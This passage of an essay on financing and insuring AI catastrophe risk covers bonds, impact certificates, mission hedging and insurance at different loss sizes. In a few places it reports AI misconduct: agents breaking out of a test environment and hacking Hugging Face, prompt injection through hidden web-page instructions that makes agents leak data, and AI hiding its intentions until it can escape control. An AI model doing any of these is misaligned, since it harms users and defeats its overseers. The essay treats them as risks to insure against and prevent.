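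Broome and Foley argue that nobody, present or future, would have to make a sacrifice to limit climate change. They imagine an island whose smog blows onto a neighbouring island, and whose people also regularly float gifts downwind. The neighbours can't send anything back against the wind, but the polluters can cut the smog and keep some of the gifts as compensation. The present generation likewise leaves its descendants roads and cities as well as greenhouse gases. It could leave them fewer roads and a better climate without reducing its own consumption.

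The bonds would bring this about by raising interest rates, which would discourage the least profitable conventional investments. Broome and Foley stress that this is not literally borrowing from the future, since future taxpayers would repay future bondholders. That answers the objection that paying for climate policy must reduce other spending that benefits people today. The University of Nottingham's *Can our grandchildren help us fund the transition to net zero?* describes this objection and one other, that it is immoral to make future generations pay for a problem they did not cause. Broome and Foley accept that an injustice would remain, but think governments have shown that they will not agree to a sacrifice.

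Lenders would have to trust the bank for centuries, but a government could leave it at any time. Broome and Foley therefore propose requiring governments to belong to the bank if they want to be in the World Trade Organization and the International Monetary Fund.

The forum post *Is there anything like “green bonds” for x-risk mitigation?* asks whether the idea could work for existential risk, but nobody in the discussion names a working example. An AI safety bank would need its own source of income, perhaps a tax on the chips that AI developers use. It would have less need to charge future generations. Carbon dioxide does damage over centuries, but if advanced AI becomes dangerous within a decade or two, most people who pay for safety would also benefit from it.

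### Paying investors if the disaster does not happen

Ronnie Horesh, an economist, proposes "social policy bonds" that pay only if a goal is met, whereas vaccine bonds and climate bonds would pay investors the same amount however well the money was spent. *Eighty-five seconds to catastrophe* (Horesh, 2026) describes a plan in which governments, charities and members of the public would put money into a locked fund, and bondholders would receive it if 30 years passed without a nuclear conflict. Investors could fund any work they thought would help, from diplomacy to public campaigns.

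Social impact bonds, which exist in about 30 countries, also pay for results, but investors have to hold them to the end. They therefore suit narrow goals that take a few years, such as reducing reoffending in one town. Horesh would let investors trade the new bonds, so that an investor could buy them, reduce the danger, sell them at a higher price and leave the next steps to the buyer.

Suppose the bonds promise $1 billion in 30 years, the yearly risk of nuclear conflict is 1%, and the interest rate is 2%. The chance of 30 years without nuclear conflict is 74%, so the bonds are worth about $408 million today. Halving the yearly risk would raise the chance to 86% and the value to $475 million. The holders would therefore spend up to $67 million to halve the risk. This is a small reward for such an achievement, but the backers could increase it by enlarging the fund.

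The free-rider problem returns if many people own the bonds. *Disaster prevention*, a page on Horesh's website Social Policy Bonds, argues that the price would fall until large investors had bought enough bonds to make action worthwhile, and that these investors would then cooperate. But small holders may refuse to sell. If they know a buyer is about to raise the bonds' value to $475 million, they will keep their bonds and share the gain, or sell only at the higher price. The buyer then pays for all the work and makes little profit.

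*Disaster prevention* also describes bonds that would become worthless if any single event killed, say, 100,000 people within 48 hours. This would give investors a reason to look for dangers the issuer had not thought of. However, a pandemic that killed 40,000 people a day for 100 days would kill four million without affecting the bonds. Natural disasters would also make the bonds a poor tool for preventing an AI catastrophe. At least five earthquakes and cyclones since 1970 have probably killed over 100,000 people each. If such disasters strike once a decade on average, the chance of avoiding them for the 50 years that Horesh suggests is less than 1%, so investors would almost certainly lose their money even if they removed every danger from AI.

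A bond that defaulted only if humanity died out would give its owner no more reason to reduce the risk of extinction than an ordinary 30-year government bond, which also pays only if somebody is alive to collect. Issuing such bonds would strengthen that incentive only if it increased the total amount people had invested in the distant future.

Horesh also hopes the bonds would show what prevention costs. *Complexity is fraud* (2025), from Horesh's blog, treats the gap between the sale price and the final payout as the market's estimate of the cost of reaching the goal. But the gap also includes 30 years of interest and the chance of war, so in the nuclear example it is $592 million even if nobody does anything. No government is known to have issued tradable bonds of this kind, so there is no record of how investors behave.

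### Buying results afterwards

A donor who cannot tell which projects will succeed can wait and reward the ones that did. Impact certificates let investors fund the projects in the meantime. Suppose a researcher needs $20,000 to develop a test for deceptive AI models, and an investor thinks there is a 25% chance that a foundation will later pay a $100,000 prize for it. A certificate that entitles its owner to the prize is worth $25,000 on average, so the investor can sensibly buy it from the researcher for $20,000. If the test fails, the investor loses the $20,000 and the foundation pays nothing.

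Manifund, a charity that grew out of the play-money site Manifold, has tried this on a small scale. It began in 2022 with a $500,000 grant to let Manifold's traders donate their winnings, and then ran a certificate round for forecasting projects with the blogger Scott Alexander. In 2023, it distributed about $2 million, including ordinary grants, mainly to AI safety and other causes popular with effective altruists.

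*What happened to impact markets*, a retrospective by one of Manifund's founders, concludes that the small trials "didn't pan out". Few people had the skill and time to value projects as investors would, and the arrangements were too complicated for the sums involved. When the founder offered a session on impact markets at a conference in 2026, nobody signed up. The retrospective suggests that many projects could become companies instead. Early supporters would buy shares, and foundations could later pay the company a prize or buy its services. Manifund still thinks impact markets could work at large scale, and plans demonstrations with pretend money.

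Prizes for success can also encourage recklessness. An investor can lose only the purchase price, so a project with a 50% chance of a breakthrough and a 50% chance of starting an epidemic looks as attractive as one with the same chance of a breakthrough that does no harm if it fails. A foundation could refuse to reward projects that had been too dangerous to attempt, even if they turned out well. But it would then have to estimate the risks itself, which is much of the work it wanted investors to do.

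### Borrowing now

Chow and colleagues suggest that if long-term interest rates don't reflect the danger from AI, a donor could borrow cheaply to pay for safety work now. When they wrote, the 30-year real rate on US government debt was 1.6%, so a donor who could borrow $100 million at that rate would owe $161 million in today's money after 30 years. At the March 2026 rate of 2.75%, the donor would owe $226 million.

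Even at a fair interest rate, borrowing can make sense for a problem with a deadline. A donor who expects the dangerous period to end by 2040 has no use for money for safety work in 2056. But few donors could borrow for 30 years at close to the government's rate. Lenders want collateral or a reliable income, and a charity that depends on yearly donations has neither. The borrower must also repay if the world survives, even if the safety work is why it survived. Governments can use this strategy more easily because they can repay from future taxes.

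### Owning shares that rise with the danger

Mission hedging means holding assets that gain value as a problem gets worse, so that a donor has more money when it is most needed. *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (Roth Tran, 2019) gives the first formal model of the idea. A foundation that fights climate change might buy shares in oil companies, because high oil profits would tend to come with high emissions.

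Suppose a foundation has $100 million to spend on AI safety. Fast and slow AI progress are equally likely, and a dollar spent on safety does three times as much good if progress is fast. A broad mix of shares would grow to $150 million either way. AI shares would grow to $240 million if progress is fast and shrink to $60 million if it is slow, which is also $150 million on average. The table shows how much the foundation would have on average with each investment. The last column converts its donations to the amount that would do the same good under slow progress.

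| Investment | If progress is fast | If progress is slow | Average value of donations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad mix of shares | $150 million | $150 million | $300 million |
| AI shares that always follow progress | $240 million | $60 million | $390 million |
| AI shares that follow progress loosely | $168 million | $132 million | $318 million |
| Broad mix, partly bought with borrowed money | $165 million | $165 million | $330 million |

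The third row assumes a correlation of 0.2 between AI shares and AI progress, so the shares move in the right direction only 60% of the time. The 0.2 figure comes from *Philanthropists probably shouldn't mission hedge AI progress*, a 2022 essay that found a correlation of about 0.21 between industries' revenues and their share returns. Chip makers' shares followed progress on AI tests hardly better than the S&P 500 did. The essay concludes that donors would usually do better to borrow and buy a broader mix of investments, as in the last row, but that hedging could do better if AI shares were very volatile and followed progress closely.

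AI companies have since risen sharply in value. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's valuation rose from $4.1 billion in spring 2023 to $350 billion in January 2026. An early investor who planned to donate the profits would have far more to give than one who bought a broad mix of shares. But one boom doesn't show that AI share prices will track AI progress in future.

One objection is that the foundation would be financing the companies it worries about. This is clearest when it buys new shares from a start-up, which can spend the money on larger models. Buying existing shares from another investor gives the company no money directly, though a higher share price helps it raise capital and pay staff. A foundation that owns AI shares may also become reluctant to support rules that would reduce their value. Roth Tran told the American Economic Association (2019) that mission hedging was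 "a specific strategy for specific foundations" and not an argument against selling objectionable shares in general.

The price of AI shares also depends on profits rather than on how dangerous AI is, so the shares could collapse after a serious AI accident, just when the foundation most wanted to spend. Even charities that never chose to hedge face this risk, because much of their future funding may come from AI fortunes. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports an estimate that the co-founders, Anthropic's employees and the OpenAI Foundation have about $370 billion for philanthropy. Giving away a tenth each year would provide $37 billion, but this depends on the two companies' valuations and their plans to list on the stock market. TNW warns that if AI shares fell, the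 budget for checking AI systems would shrink.

### How much prevention would be worth

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, estimates what society should be willing to pay. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head. How much to spend also depends on how well the spending works:

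*s* / (1 − *s*) = η × δ × *V*

Here *s* is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, δ is the risk of extinction, and *V* is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. The effectiveness of spending, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. With cautious values of 0.01 for η, 1% for δ and 180 for *V*, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so society should spend about 1.8% of its income.

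Jones's fuller model assumes a 1% risk of extinction over about ten years. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending the equivalent of one year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which cuts the risk to 0.67%. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, and it was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. These figures place no value on future generations.

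In a third of the runs, the best amount to spend was zero, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. Lowering the initial risk from 1% to 0.1% also reduces the main estimate to zero. The effectiveness of spending is the weakest assumption, since Jones had no data on it and tried values from useless to almost perfect. The model therefore gives good reason to think large spending could be worthwhile, but it cannot show which projects to fund.

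One per cent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026). Other sums look small beside it:

| Source of money | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| Manifund, all programmes, 2023 | $2 million |
| Vaccine bonds, average delivered to Gavi since 2006 | $0.3 billion |
| Coefficient Giving, all causes, 2026 | $2 billion |
| Projected giving from AI fortunes, all causes | $37 billion |
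| 1% of American GDP | $310 billion |

Coefficient Giving is one of the main funders of AI safety, but about half of its 2026 total is for global health. The projected AI fortunes would cover only 12% of Jones's minimum even if they all went to safety. Only governments could raise the rest, perhaps through the tax on AI chips that Jones mentions or risk-based indemnity fees like Trout's.

Researchers probably could not spend $310 billion a year well. In November 2025, Coefficient Giving awarded $36.6 million to Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be working against their users. With $310 billion, a government could make about 8,500 grants of that size every year.

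### Proving that a disaster was prevented

Spending on prevention is hard to evaluate because nobody sees the disasters it prevents. In the nuclear example, the chance of 30 peaceful years is 74% if nobody does anything and 86% if investors halve the risk. Peace would be only 1.16 times as likely with their help, so it would be very weak evidence that they had achieved anything. Social policy bonds would still pay their holders if peace lasted, whether or not the holders had reduced the risk. The backers would recover some of the money by selling the bonds at a fair price, but they would never learn how much the spending had reduced the risk.

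Gavi can estimate that it has prevented more than 20.6 million deaths because it knows how many children received vaccines and trials have shown how well the vaccines work. There are no comparable trials for preventing an AI takeover, but funders can pay for results they can check, such as finding a dangerous flaw or reducing the number of near misses. For example, Redwood helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Others can judge whether the investigation was accurate and whether OpenAI fixed the problems, but not whether the investigation averted a catastrophe.

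Payments for such results can also distort the work. If a foundation paid for every flaw discovered, researchers would earn the most by looking for many easy ones. *What happened to impact markets* suggests that the final buyer of good deeds will probably be God or a future superintelligent AI that shares human values. Such a buyer might be able to work out which projects had mattered, but researchers need to pay their staff long before it could pay them.

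## How each instrument fares as the loss grows

The size of a disaster strongly affects whether a market can price it, pay for it or encourage developers to prevent it. An instrument that works for an AI accident costing $500 million may be useless for one costing $20 trillion.

### $500 million

Insurers could easily afford a $500 million loss. The broker Aon puts global reinsurance capital, the money that reinsurers and their investors hold against unexpectedly large claims, at a record $800 billion in mid-2026 (Jimenez-Sanchez, 2026, *Record $800bn reinsurance capital offers insurers growth opportunities heading into 1.1*). Another broker, Gallagher Re, uses a narrower definition and puts it at nearly $688 billion (Insurance Business, 2026, *Reinsurers enter 2027 renewals with record capital*). Catastrophe bonds outstanding at the end of June were worth $65.6 billion, also a record (Artemis,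 2026, *Q2 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report*). The fund manager SCOR Investment Partners expects that total to pass $70 billion soon (Willard, 2026, *Cat bond issuance can reach $25bn in 2026*).

Gallagher Re thinks reinsurers have more capital than they can find uses for, so a shortage of money does not explain why AI cover is scarce. In May, investors bought a single $1.5 billion bond covering the American insurer State Farm against natural disasters. They have provided far less cover for unfamiliar risks. According to Artemis, public bonds for dangers such as cyberattacks and terrorism raised just over $1.1 billion in 2025, about 4% of the year's total. Reinsurance News reports that a private bond from Hannover Re covering cloud outages in early 2026 was worth only $35 million. A developer that wanted $500 million of AI liability cover would need ten of the largest specialist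 policies now on sale.

If insurers and developers could agree on what triggers a payout, the price of insurance against a $500 million loss would probably follow beliefs about the danger fairly well, because such a loss would not make investors noticeably poorer and accidents of this size might happen often enough for insurers to learn from their mistakes. The insurance would have only a modest effect on how a large developer behaves. At its latest rate, Anthropic earns $500 million in revenue in less than three days, so it could pay the damages itself and already has a reason to avoid them. Insurance would matter more for a start-up, or if the insurer required precautions that the developer had overlooked.

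### $50 billion

Insurers have paid for natural disasters of this size. The Los Angeles fires of January 2025 cost them $40 billion, which puts the fires among the ten costliest insured events on record, according to Swiss Re Institute's *Natural catastrophes in 2025* (2026). The largest insured loss, from Hurricane Katrina in 2005, was roughly $100 billion in today's money.

An AI loss of $50 billion would be harder to insure if it came from one fault in a widely used model. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies that each pay $5 million, and each customer has a 1% yearly chance of a claim. The insurer would pay $500 million a year on average. If the claims are independent, $650 million would cover them in more than 99 years out of 100. But if all the customers rely on the same model, and claims arise only when it fails for everyone at once, the insurer has a 1% chance each year of owing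 $50 billion.

Capital is expensive because its owners want a return for putting it at risk. If they want five percentage points a year more than they could earn safely, the insurer has to charge about $507 million in total when the claims are independent, but about $2.9 billion for the same average payout when the claims all arrive together.

Leung and colleagues test AI risks against six conditions for private insurance. They find that the risk of depending on a few AI models fails three of the conditions: losses are not independent, they have no clear upper limit, and the premium would be too high. None of the products they examined covers losses from one model failure that spreads across many insurers' customers.

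The $800 billion of reinsurance capital also has to cover other disasters. Swiss Re Institute estimates a 10% chance that natural disasters will cost insurers about $320 billion or more in 2026. The companies covered in S&P Global's *Global Reinsurers Keep Natural Catastrophe Exposure Under Control* have budgeted only about $21 billion for their share of losses in a typical year. Data centres add to the demand for this capital. Willard (2026) reports in *ILS capital can absorb data centre exposures* that their rapid construction is creating unprecedented concentrations of risk. An AI-assisted attack that damaged them could produce property and liability claims on the same day.

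A $50 billion catastrophe bond would be about three-quarters the size of the whole existing market, so most of the loss would fall on the developer and its victims. Compulsory cover or a risk-based fee could change developers' conduct most at this size of loss, because it would bankrupt many developers, though not all, while courts and markets would still work. Prediction markets could also price the risk of such an accident, although informed traders might not correct the price of a distant, unlikely event.

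### $1 trillion

A $1 trillion loss would exceed all the world's reinsurance capital. Ordinary insurers also have capital, including roughly $1 trillion held by American property and liability insurers, but it also backs policies for drivers and homeowners. If AI claims bankrupted those insurers, people with no connection to AI could lose their protection against fires and storms. Holders of hurricane bonds would not have to pay AI claims, since their money is in separate funds.

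Stock and bond markets hold far more money than insurers. The financial system carried on normally after Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value in one day. In principle, investors around the world could share a $1 trillion loss through catastrophe bonds. But they would want a higher spread, as they would for the smaller AI bonds proposed so far, because the disaster would probably also reduce the value of their shares.

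Suppose investors keep 80% of their wealth in shares and 20% in cash, and are considering a small purchase of AI bonds with a 2% yearly chance of total loss. If the disaster cuts share prices by 40%, their wealth falls by 32%. With γ, their aversion to risk, at 4, an extra dollar is then worth 1/0.68⁴, or about 4.7 times as much to them as in a normal year. For each $100 of bonds, they receive the spread with a 98% chance and lose $100 with a 2% chance, so they break even when

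0.98 × spread = 0.02 × $100 × 4.7

The spread has to be about 9.5%, compared with 2% if share prices did not fall. It rises quickly with the size of the crash:

| Fall in share prices | Value of an extra dollar (normal year = 1) | Spread needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2% |
| 20% | 2 | 4% |
| 40% | 4.7 | 9.5% |
| 60% | 13.7 | 28% |

The true chance of disaster is 2% in every row. In the second quarter of 2026, the average catastrophe bond paid 2.29 times its expected loss, according to Artemis. Applying that ratio to a 9.5% spread would imply a chance of disaster of about 4%, and applying it to a 28% spread would imply 12%. Even an accurate calculation would require forecasting the crash as well as the disaster. The spread might also be higher than the table suggests, for the same reasons as on hurricane bonds.

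At such prices, few developers would buy cover voluntarily. The US government could pay for a $1 trillion disaster, about 3% of the country's yearly output. It approved about $4.6 trillion in relief during the COVID-19 pandemic. But to make developers more careful, it would have to charge them beforehand, as Trout proposes.

### $20 trillion

A loss of $20 trillion is roughly a sixth of the world's yearly output, and somewhat more than the estimated cost of COVID-19 to the United States. Insurance can spread a loss among more people but cannot reduce the total. If nearly everyone has become poorer, compensation for the worst-hit victims has to come from people who have also suffered losses.

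Even money set aside in advance might not be available. US government debt is the usual collateral for catastrophe bonds. In March 2020, so many investors tried to sell it at once that the Federal Reserve had to buy hundreds of billions of dollars' worth to keep the market working. Many blockchain markets use stablecoins, digital tokens meant to stay worth a dollar. One of the largest, USDC, briefly fell below 90 cents in March 2023 because its issuer had $3.3 billion in a bank that had just failed. Both markets recovered, but they might not after a much larger disaster. If an AI-assisted attack corrupted bank records, it might be impossible to establish who owned the collateral, even if it still existed. And if governments printed money to pay for the damage, inflation would reduce what a fixed payout could buy.

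Courts might also struggle to settle claims. After the September 2001 attacks, the leaseholder of the World Trade Center and its insurers disputed whether the two plane strikes counted as one event or two. The last insurers did not settle until 2007, even though American courts worked normally throughout.

Doubts about payment make prices harder to interpret. Suppose a contract pays $100 after a $20 trillion disaster, the chance of disaster is 1%, and a dollar would be worth twice as much afterwards. If traders think they would have a 60% chance of collecting, the contract is worth $1.20. They then learn that the danger is more serious than they thought, so they raise the chance of disaster to 1.5% but lower the chance of collecting to 35%. The price falls to $1.05, even though traders now think the disaster is 50% more likely.

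Charging developers in advance avoids the problem of collecting after a loss. A fair fee for a 0.01% yearly chance of a $20 trillion loss would be $2 billion, about 3% of Anthropic's latest annualized revenue. That is enough to justify expensive safeguards, though the fee could easily be ten times too high or too low.

### When the average loss has no limit

For some kinds of risk, the average loss depends mostly on disasters that nobody has seen. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year of an AI accident that costs at least $500 million, and accidents ten times as large are a tenth as likely. Accidents costing between $500 million and $5 billion add about $115 million to the average yearly loss. Accidents costing between $5 billion and $50 billion add another $115 million, and so does every further tenfold range. If accidents ten times as large were a fifth as likely, each range would add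 twice as much as the one before. In either case, the average would be infinite if losses had no upper limit.

An insurer can avoid this problem by limiting its policy to $500 million. Its average payout for these accidents is then $50 million a year, however bad the largest might be. Somebody else then has to bear the losses above the limit, and the average of those is much harder to estimate.

The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 2009 that the value of preparing for a disaster could be infinite, even though the average loss in dollars must be finite because people cannot lose more than everything they have. If γ is 2, an extra dollar becomes four times as valuable each time consumption halves. Suppose each further halving is a third as likely as the one before. Each deeper collapse then adds more to the average value of an extra dollar than the one before, so the average is infinite.

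The average value of an extra future dollar is finite if the logarithm of consumption follows a bell curve of known width, because the chances of extreme collapses eventually shrink much faster than the value of a dollar rises. But people have to estimate the width from limited experience, and allowing for that uncertainty gives a curve with fatter tails. Far enough out, each further halving of consumption is almost as likely as the last. If *c* is future consumption divided by today's, the average of *c*^(−γ) is then infinite for any γ above zero. Weitzman concludes in his dismal theorem that society should give up an unlimited amount of consumption now to guarantee one extra unit in the future.

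In the main reply, the economist William Nordhaus pointed out in 2011 that the theorem holds only if the tails are very fat and the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. The second condition implies that people would pay almost anything to remove even the tiniest chance of total ruin, but they do not behave that way. If survival has a large but finite value, as in Jones's estimates of how much to spend on AI safety, the amount worth paying to reduce the risk is finite too. Weitzman accepted that a limit was necessary but argued that the result could depend heavily on where economists set it.

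Nordhaus's reply seems right about the infinite answer, but Weitzman still has a point that a cost-benefit calculation can depend more on assumptions about the worst outcomes than on data. The theorem also assumes that someone can guarantee a unit of future consumption, which no market can do if the disaster might destroy the collateral.

### Extinction

After human extinction, nobody would be left to pay or collect, so only payments made beforehand could influence a developer. If a government charged for the risk at the American figure of $10 million per life, a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of extinction would cost the developer about $820 billion a year, or 12 times Anthropic's latest annualized revenue. A fee that high would amount to a ban, so it would be simpler for the government to decide directly whether the project should go ahead.

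### Whether small disasters teach the right lessons

The best argument for insuring smaller losses is that many precautions help against disasters of every size. If a developer protects its models from theft, records what its AI agents do and can shut them down quickly, it is less likely to cause either a $50 million accident or a $1 trillion one.

An AI agent has what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta" if it can see private data, reads material from untrusted sources and can send information out. An attacker can then hide instructions in a web page that trick the agent into leaking the data. The only reliable defence is to remove one of the three abilities. If insurers required this before they sold a $50 million policy, they would prevent many ordinary leaks and make it harder for somebody to hijack thousands of agents at once. Leung and colleagues find no sign that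 current insurance products charge more for agents with all three abilities.

Governments could extend the insurers' influence by covering losses above the limits of private policies, as the United States does for nuclear accidents. They could offer this protection only to developers that meet their insurers' safety standards. A developer might then accept strict conditions on a $500 million policy because it would otherwise lose government cover worth much more. Insurers would also collect records of smaller accidents, which could help governments set fees for covering larger ones.

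How much an insurer's safeguards against small accidents would reduce the worst risks depends on how many causes the two share. Suppose a developer has a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, and its insurer makes it adopt safeguards that halve the number of small accidents. If 80% of the catastrophic risk comes from the same causes, and the safeguards halve that part too, the chance of a catastrophe falls to 0.06%. If only 10% does, it falls to 0.095%. The developer might then feel safe enough to run twice as many agents. If that doubled the remaining risk, the chance of a catastrophe would rise to 0.12% or 0.19%, which is higher in both cases than before the safeguards.

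The oil company BP made a similar mistake about its safety record. In March 2005, an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. An independent panel found that BP had taken its falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that the refinery's dangerous processes were under control. But precautions against slips and falls do little to stop a tower from overfilling with flammable liquid. On the day of the Deepwater Horizon explosion in 2010, which killed 11 people, executives were visiting the rig partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without a serious injury.

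AI insurance could encourage the same mistake. Leung and colleagues studied 55 threats and found that copyright infringement was one of the two that the most products claimed to cover, with false answers close behind. An insurer trying to reduce copyright claims might pay for better filters, which would do nothing to stop terrorists from using AI to design a pathogen. Small accidents would also reveal little about an AI that behaved well until it was powerful enough to escape human control. Training it to avoid every mistake that people noticed might even teach it to hide its intentions.

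The connection between small and large accidents is probably strongest for security failures and badly supervised agents, and weakest for deliberate misuse and AI systems that deceive their developers. Governments could therefore require safeguards against misuse and deception as a condition of the cover they provide, even if those safeguards would never save a private insurer money.

| AI-caused loss | Who could pay | Would a price form? | Would it follow beliefs? | Could it change developers' conduct? |
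|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | Large developers, or several insurers | Yes, with a clear trigger | Fairly well | A little, mainly through insurers' conditions |
| $50 billion | The richest developers, or a joint fund | Yes, but cover would be scarce | Roughly | Yes, if cover or a risk-based fee were compulsory |
| $1 trillion | Governments | Yes, but far above the expected loss | Poorly, because of the market crash | Only if governments charged in advance |
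| $20 trillion | Governments, in part | Perhaps | Very poorly, because traders might not collect | Only through advance fees or regulation |
| Extinction | Nobody | Not for a payment afterwards | No | Only through advance fees or regulation |
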